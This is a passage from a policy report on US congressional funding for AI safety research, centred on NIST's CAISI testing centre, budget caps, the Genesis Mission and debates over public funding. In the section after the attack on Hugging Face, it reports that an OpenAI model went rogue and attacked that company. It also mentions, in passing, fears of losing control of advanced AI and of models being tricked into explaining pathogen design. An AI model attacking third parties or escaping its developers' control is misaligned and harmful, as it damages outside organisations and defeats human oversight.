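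The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because a centre with $100 million that was allowed too few specialists would have to spend much of the money on contractors or computing, and would still need experts to design the tests and interpret the results.

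On the same day, the committee approved other bills that would give NIST five more tasks, including tracking flaws in AI systems and measuring how much energy and water data centres use. If Congress enacts these bills without increasing NIST's budget, the new tasks will compete with CAISI for money.

### What a statute would add

Obernolte argues for a statute mainly because it would provide continuity. He called it "unhealthy" for each new administration to set up its own agency for work the country needs permanently. Kratsios agreed that establishing the centre in law was an important part of the administration's AI plans.

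Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre kept its budget throughout, but the public could no longer see much of the work it paid for.

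A statute would prevent a President from abolishing CAISI without Congress's approval, and could require it to publish its findings. It probably would not stop the White House from choosing another director, and more money would not give CAISI more influence. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology shortly before the administration used export controls to block the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, CAISI's findings had little effect on the decision, which came from a struggle among the President's advisers and business leaders.

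Obernolte's Great American AI Act draft would also establish the centre. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced their own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February 2026. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but never became law. The bill would make it easier for the government to hire AI experts and would require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats that AI makes worse, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that it would also create testbeds where NIST, NSF and the Energy Department would evaluate the "capabilities and limitations" of AI systems. The Energy Department's laboratories could give the testers computing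 power that NIST could not afford. The standards would remain voluntary, so companies could ignore the results.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work on a larger scale. In July 2026 Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Since CAISI had $10 million a year, the institute had nearly $60 million. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it was spending close to 30 times as much per person.

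If Congress provided the $20 million in H.R. 9363, the British institute would still have almost three times as much money as CAISI. With $100 million, CAISI would have about 1.7 times the British budget, but it would still need time to catch up because it would first have to recruit staff whom companies also want.

The British institute's work is also more visible. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British testers found, and none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI found less, because it may have reported problems privately to the companies or to other agencies, where outside researchers can't learn from them.

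Neither CAISI nor the British institute can order a company to change a model, but the British institute seems to have more influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Congress could match the institute's budget in a single appropriations bill, but could not as easily give CAISI's staff similar access to the President.

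### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. The next day, at a House Science Committee hearing, Obernolte said that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year", the sum he had already proposed in June. Kratsios told him that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit specialists for temporary government posts, but did not name a sum.

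In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Such safeguards would not necessarily include more money for testing.

Two of the main FY2027 budget proposals came before the attack. The White House wanted to raise NIST's AI funding by 30 percent, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. It sought an increase for no other NIST program and would have cut the agency's overall budget by more than half. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's Democrats, the bill would provide $725 million for NIST research, excluding members' projects, about 14 percent less than in FY2026.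 CAISI's funding could still rise within that smaller total if NIST gave priority to AI.

The Senate bill appeared on 12 November, almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters had time to respond. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI among the fields the money would support. NIST received $1.85 billion in FY2026, but $663 million of that was for projects that members had chosen. The committee's summary doesn't mention CAISI, so it is unclear from the NIST total whether the attack led senators to seek more money for CAISI.

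Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by mid-November, and there was no sign that the stopgap law in force until 11 December made an exception for CAISI. Democrats had reason to wait because they will control both chambers in the new year. Patty Murray, who is likely to oversee Senate appropriations then, wanted another stopgap until the new Congress takes over, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). Under an ordinary extension, CAISI would begin 2027 with the same maximum of $10 million a year that Congress set for it in FY2024.

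## Explanations for the gap between requests and funding

In June 2023, after Marcus testified but before Bengio and Russell did, Congress capped appropriations for the next two years. Tight budgets are the most obvious explanation for why so little money for AI safety followed. Another is that the scientists spoke to committees that do not control appropriations and asked for nothing specific enough to put in a spending bill. Members may also have cared more about competing with China, or doubted that taxpayers needed to pay for this research at all.

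### Tight budgets

House Republicans agreed to let the government borrow more in exchange for the caps, which limited discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year through appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Caps in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* (2023) gives the limit for nondefence programs as $703.65 billion in FY2024 and, after a 1 percent increase, $710.69 billion in FY2025. If Congress exceeded a limit, the President had to make across-the-board cuts to bring spending back under it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the caps would lower appropriations over the two years by $246 billion compared with its earlier projections, including $236 billion from nondefence programs.

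NSF and NIST each lost 8 percent of their budgets in FY2024. Ambrose (2024), in *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*, attributes the cuts to budget caps. Congress had evaded the previous year's negotiated limits with a $1 billion supplement for NSF but was unwilling to do so again. FedScoop reported an estimate that President Biden's next budget request fell $8.5 billion short of the CHIPS and Science Act's targets for NSF, NIST and the Energy Department's Office of Science.

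Continuing resolutions made it harder to start or expand programs. The 2023 law was meant to discourage them. If one was still in force on 1 January, the defence cap would fall by tens of billions of dollars, and automatic cuts would take effect on 30 April unless Congress had passed full-year bills by then. Congress still funded all of FY2025 through a continuing resolution, which left out the increase NIST had requested for its AI work.

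A scholar at the University of North Carolina said the computer science department had limited its recruitment to three graduate researchers starting in 2024 because it lacked money (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

The caps help explain why Congress funded nothing on the scale Bengio had in mind. A program costing $10 billion a year, comparable to the Manhattan Project, would have used 1.4 percent of the nondefence money allowed in FY2024, and the $32 billion a year in the senators' roadmap would have used about 4.5 percent. But doubling NSF's safety program, SLES, would have cost only another $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of 1 percent of NSF's appropriation, so tight budgets do little to explain why Congress didn't provide it. In the same year, appropriators cut NIST's budget but still let it spend up to $10 million on the new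 AI Safety Institute.

The law also allowed Congress and the President to exempt any amount, for any purpose, by designating it as emergency spending. They exempted $56.5 billion of nondefence money this way in FY2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act’s Discretionary Spending Limits* (2025). This included $234 million for NSF construction, which was not disaster relief. Schumer's emergency plan for AI was therefore legally possible, but it needed political support. Ambrose thought Congress might be reluctant to pass another special measure after spending more than $4 trillion on the pandemic and hundreds of billions on infrastructure and other programs.

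The caps, which applied only to FY2024 and FY2025, forced Congress to make choices but did not determine what it chose. The Energy Department's Office of Science gained 1.7 percent in FY2024, while the caps were in force. In FY2026, without them, Congress gave the office 1.9 percent more but cut NSF by another 3.4 percent. *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the office's computing program got the largest increase, 7.7 percent, and that Congress expected the program to lead the department's AI work.

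### Money for AI in other sciences

The Genesis Mission, a White House effort to use AI for scientific discovery, is the clearest sign that AI could attract money during these years. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 without a defined budget. In March 2026 the Energy Department offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply AI to more than 20 challenges in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology and nuclear energy. According to Liu, the smaller awards would be worth $500,000 to $750,000 and the larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. A single award of the maximum size would equal three quarters of what NSF planned to spend on SLES in total. The call was meant to speed up other sciences, so its money counts as safety funding only where individual projects state a safety purpose.

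On 22 July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" to the Genesis Mission from over 15 agencies (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). This was a pledge by the executive branch, not an appropriation. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee the same day that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

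Agencies have explained only part of the total. AIP reports that the Energy Department would provide over $250 million for research awards from its own budget. The Defense Department planned to commit over $200 million in FY2026 and over $1.3 billion in FY2027, which had not yet begun. Skinner reports that the department's plans include a computing project on biosecurity, with $30 million in the first year and $150 million in the second. Some of that project might qualify as safety research if it aims to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, but the word "biosecurity" alone does not establish that purpose.

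Congress appropriated some new money for AI in science, though much less than $5 billion. The table lists it separately from the money in the pledge.

| Money | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Increase for the Energy Department's Office of Science, FY2026 | $160 million | New appropriation, shared among all the office's fields |
| Preparing Energy Department data for AI, 2025 | $150 million | New money in a budget reconciliation law |
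| Energy Department research awards for Genesis | Over $250 million | The department's own budget |
| Defense Department commitments, FY2026 | Over $200 million | That year's budget |
| Defense Department commitments, FY2027 | Over $1.3 billion | A budget for a year that had not begun |
| Contributions from members of the Genesis consortium | Over $800 million | Participants, possibly including donated services |

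The White House described the $5 billion as federal, so the consortium's contributions may not count toward it. They might include gifts such as Google's promised $40 million in AI services and cloud credits. Without these contributions, the Energy and Defense sums come to about $1.75 billion, roughly a third of the pledge.

The pledge partly supports the budget explanation, because an administration with plenty of new money would not have needed to take it from other research. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that he welcomed the Energy Department's call but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55 percent cut to NSF. However, agencies that could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars to AI in science could also have found $10 million for AI safety.

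The White House's redirection of funds is better evidence of the President's priorities than of Congress's, but House appropriators made a similar choice in their FY2027 bills, putting AI for science ahead of other research when funds were limited. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $125 million more for the Office of Science, with greater support for AI and the Genesis Mission. It also proposed cutting NSF by 20 percent (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The energy bill would also move money away from renewable energy while raising spending on AI (Picon, 2026, *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*). The committee's chair, Tom Cole, listed support for Genesis among the bill's merits, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

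### Speaking to the wrong committees

The scientists made their clearest requests in 2023 at Judiciary Committee hearings and at Schumer's forum, neither of which could appropriate money. Agency officials have a more direct route because the President's budget presents their requests to the appropriators every year, while a professor who testifies once about regulation has no comparable way to follow up. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission at the Energy Department, had already received what he called "fantastic support" from Congress when he publicly pressed for more AI supercomputers in April 2026.

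Yet appropriators had heard about AI safety. The four senators addressed their roadmap's funding list to the Appropriations Committee, and the 24 organizations that supported NIST's AI work wrote to the senators in charge of its budget. By FY2026, the Senate committee was endorsing interpretability research in its own report, though it did not specify an amount of funding. This suggests that lack of awareness was not the only obstacle to funding.

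Committees that write policy can also review budgets. The House Science Committee held its July 2026 hearing with Kratsios to assess the President's FY2027 request, according to the committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Members could question him publicly about NSF's delayed grants, but they could not appropriate money to replace them.

The scientists' choice of audience is well documented, but its effect on funding is conjecture. The committees' texts contain no evidence that appropriators would have funded Russell's "far more" if he had asked them directly, and they would still have had to decide how much money that meant.

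### Sums, recipients and lobbyists

Supporters of NAIRR could answer that question because they had an amount, an agency to receive it and a plan for spending it. In 2025 the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, sent recommendations to Senators Rounds and Heinrich, who had asked how to speed up science with AI. Hourihan's *Eight Ways Congress Can Help U.S. Researchers Drive AI-Powered Scientific Breakthroughs* summarizes the recommendations, which included authorizing NAIRR and funding it at the task force's figure of $440 million a year.

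The same list recommends basic research to make AI "safer, more reliable, and explainable", but gives no sum for it. Universities have a reason to lobby for safety grants, since their researchers would win many of them, but in answering this request the AAU described in far more detail the help it wanted with computing, data and automated laboratories. This is understandable, because biologists, chemists and engineers can all use a supercomputer, while a program for AI safety would directly help a handful of research groups on each campus.

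NIST's supporters also asked for a specific amount, the $47.7 million that the agency itself had requested, and they probably got part of it in FY2026. NAIRR got $30 million. The university scientists' requests for safety research didn't specify an amount and led to no identifiable appropriation.

Public campaigns may help too. In 2026 Riddle reported that the Planetary Society and its partners had sent Congress more than 100,000 messages about space science. Congress gave NASA nearly $6 billion more than the President had requested, and a campaign organizer partly credited the public response. But Congress also rejected most of the proposed cuts at NSF and other agencies, and still reduced NASA's science budget by 1.1 percent. The campaign defended existing missions, which is easier than winning money for a field with hardly any federal programs.

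AI safety has organized supporters. Americans for Responsible Innovation coordinated the letter about NIST, and the AI Policy Network backed the CREATE AI Act. But their efforts went toward government testing and shared computing rather than a dedicated budget for safety research at universities.

A specific request does not guarantee funding, since Congress did not come close to the very specific total in the roadmap. Obernolte withdrew his proposal of $100 million a year for CAISI, NIST's testing centre, because he could not say exactly how much it needed. When explaining why they were putting off a figure, neither he nor the committee's chair cited spending caps or doubted the danger. Members thought the cost too uncertain to settle, even though the centre already had a staff and a record of spending.

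Based on these comparisons, the best-supported explanation for the absence of small and medium-sized safety programs is that the scientists' requests did not specify an amount or a recipient. The cases are few, and the successful requests differed from the scientists' in other ways. NAIRR, for example, serves many fields and already had a pilot. Still, appropriators had a named program to fund at both NSF and NIST, while Bengio's network of laboratories did not exist and had no written budget.

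### Competition with China

Leaders of the Appropriations Committees have cited competition with other countries as a reason to fund science. When they released the FY2026 agreement, Senator Susan Collins, the Republican chair, said it would "spur scientific research necessary to maintain U.S. competitiveness". Patty Murray, the senior Democrat, said the President's cuts would have "let our competitors do laps around us". Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) quotes both.

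The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* takes the same approach. It lists AI among several fields whose research will "enhance American competitiveness" and gives no other reason for funding AI. Gil warned that China might achieve a "strategic surprise" from which the United States could not recover, and said that time was the one luxury the United States did not have. This argument supports making AI more useful to scientists quickly and gives little reason to wait for research on control.

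But appropriators cite competitiveness to justify almost any science. The Senate summary cites it for weather and climate research in the same sentence as AI. A senator who wanted to fund alignment research could have used the argument too, since companies and government agencies may be slow to adopt systems they cannot trust. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told Liu that the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production will have the advantage, not simply the one with the best models. If he is right, research that makes AI dependable could help the United States compete.

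Rivalry with China has already led to some work on testing. The FY2026 agreement told NIST to assess advanced models from China and other "foreign adversaries" and compare them with American ones. Some of those tests could reveal dangerous capabilities, using methods that would also work on American models, while others would only show which country's models were better at mathematics.

In June 2026, Obernolte removed the share of computing that the House version of the CREATE AI Act had reserved for safety and other public-interest topics. This is the clearest case of members of Congress removing a provision for safety while keeping one for research. But he tried to raise CAISI's budget on the same day, so he was not indifferent to safety.

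Members' own words therefore support the claim that they valued competition and scientific output, but do not show that they consciously ranked safety below these goals. A member could also have wanted safety and assumed that NSF would fund a small safety program from its general budget, as it had funded SLES.

### Doubts about the case for public money

Some people who addressed Congress questioned the danger itself. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation described three ways that very advanced AI might threaten humanity: its developers might accidentally lose control of it, someone might use it to do harm, or it might upset the balance between nuclear powers. She objected to treating these possibilities as established facts, and to the phrase "God-like AI", which she said used religious imagery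 to make an uncertain claim sound more alarming.

She compared the fears to earlier ones about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Some physicists had suggested that colliders might produce black holes, and news coverage turned this into a fear, which proved unfounded, that the machine would destroy the Earth. She thought it would have been a mistake to halt physics research because of a speculative disaster.

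Researchers who fear AI could reply that physicists had better evidence that their machine was safe. Cosmic rays with more energy than the collider produces have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. There is no comparable natural evidence about machines more capable than people. Omaar's example shows that experts' alarm is not enough to establish a danger, but it does little to help estimate how likely the danger from AI is.

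Omaar did not rule out government spending. Experts disagreed and legislators could not know who was right, so she thought the most urgent task was to understand how the risks might arise. She suggested an institute modelled on the SETI Institute, a non-profit that looks for signs of extraterrestrial life and began with a government grant. The new institute would design tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and agree in advance on whom to alert and how to respond. She distinguished this from a proposed laboratory that would use large amounts of computing power and access to leading models to speed up technical safety research.

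An alarm of this kind would cost less than Bengio's laboratories, but it would go off too late if, as he warned, preparing for human-level AI takes longer than building it. Some dangers might appear before AGI does. One of Omaar's own examples was a person tricking a language model into explaining how to design a deadly pathogen, and a model could give that explanation while still being unable to do most human jobs.

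Omaar also doubted that an international scientific panel on AI safety would work, because the research was so new that the panel might settle on a "brittle consensus". That is a good argument against asking the panel for firm conclusions, but it is also a reason to fund the research, since a panel can reach better conclusions with more evidence.

Others accepted that safety research was useful but expected companies to pay for it. The blogger thezvi doubted that it was worth subsidizing work that companies already had good reasons to do. Russell and Bengio partly agreed, since both thought strict regulation would force developers to spend more on safety. A member of Congress could reasonably have preferred such rules to grants, because the companies creating the risk would then pay, rather than taxpayers.

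Supporters of independent public research reply that a company may study a problem without publishing the results, especially if they would embarrass it or help a competitor. Obernolte has made a related argument for NAIRR, and the weaknesses that Britain's institute found in leading companies' models are some evidence of the value of independent testing. Regulators would also need people outside the industry to judge companies' safety tests, so rules would increase the need for public research even if they made companies fund more of their own.

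There is also little evidence in what Congress did that members withheld research money because they preferred rules that would make companies pay. Congress had still not adopted such rules when some House Democrats called for AI safeguards in September 2026.

These objections have identifiable supporters, but none is known to have decided a vote on safety funding, and the idea that they persuaded appropriators to withhold money is conjecture. Omaar and thezvi were not members of Congress, and Senator Schumer called the danger too severe to ignore. Seven senators voted against the CREATE AI Act in committee in 2024, but their views on AI risk cannot be inferred from that vote alone, since they may have objected to the bill's cost or to a larger role for NSF.
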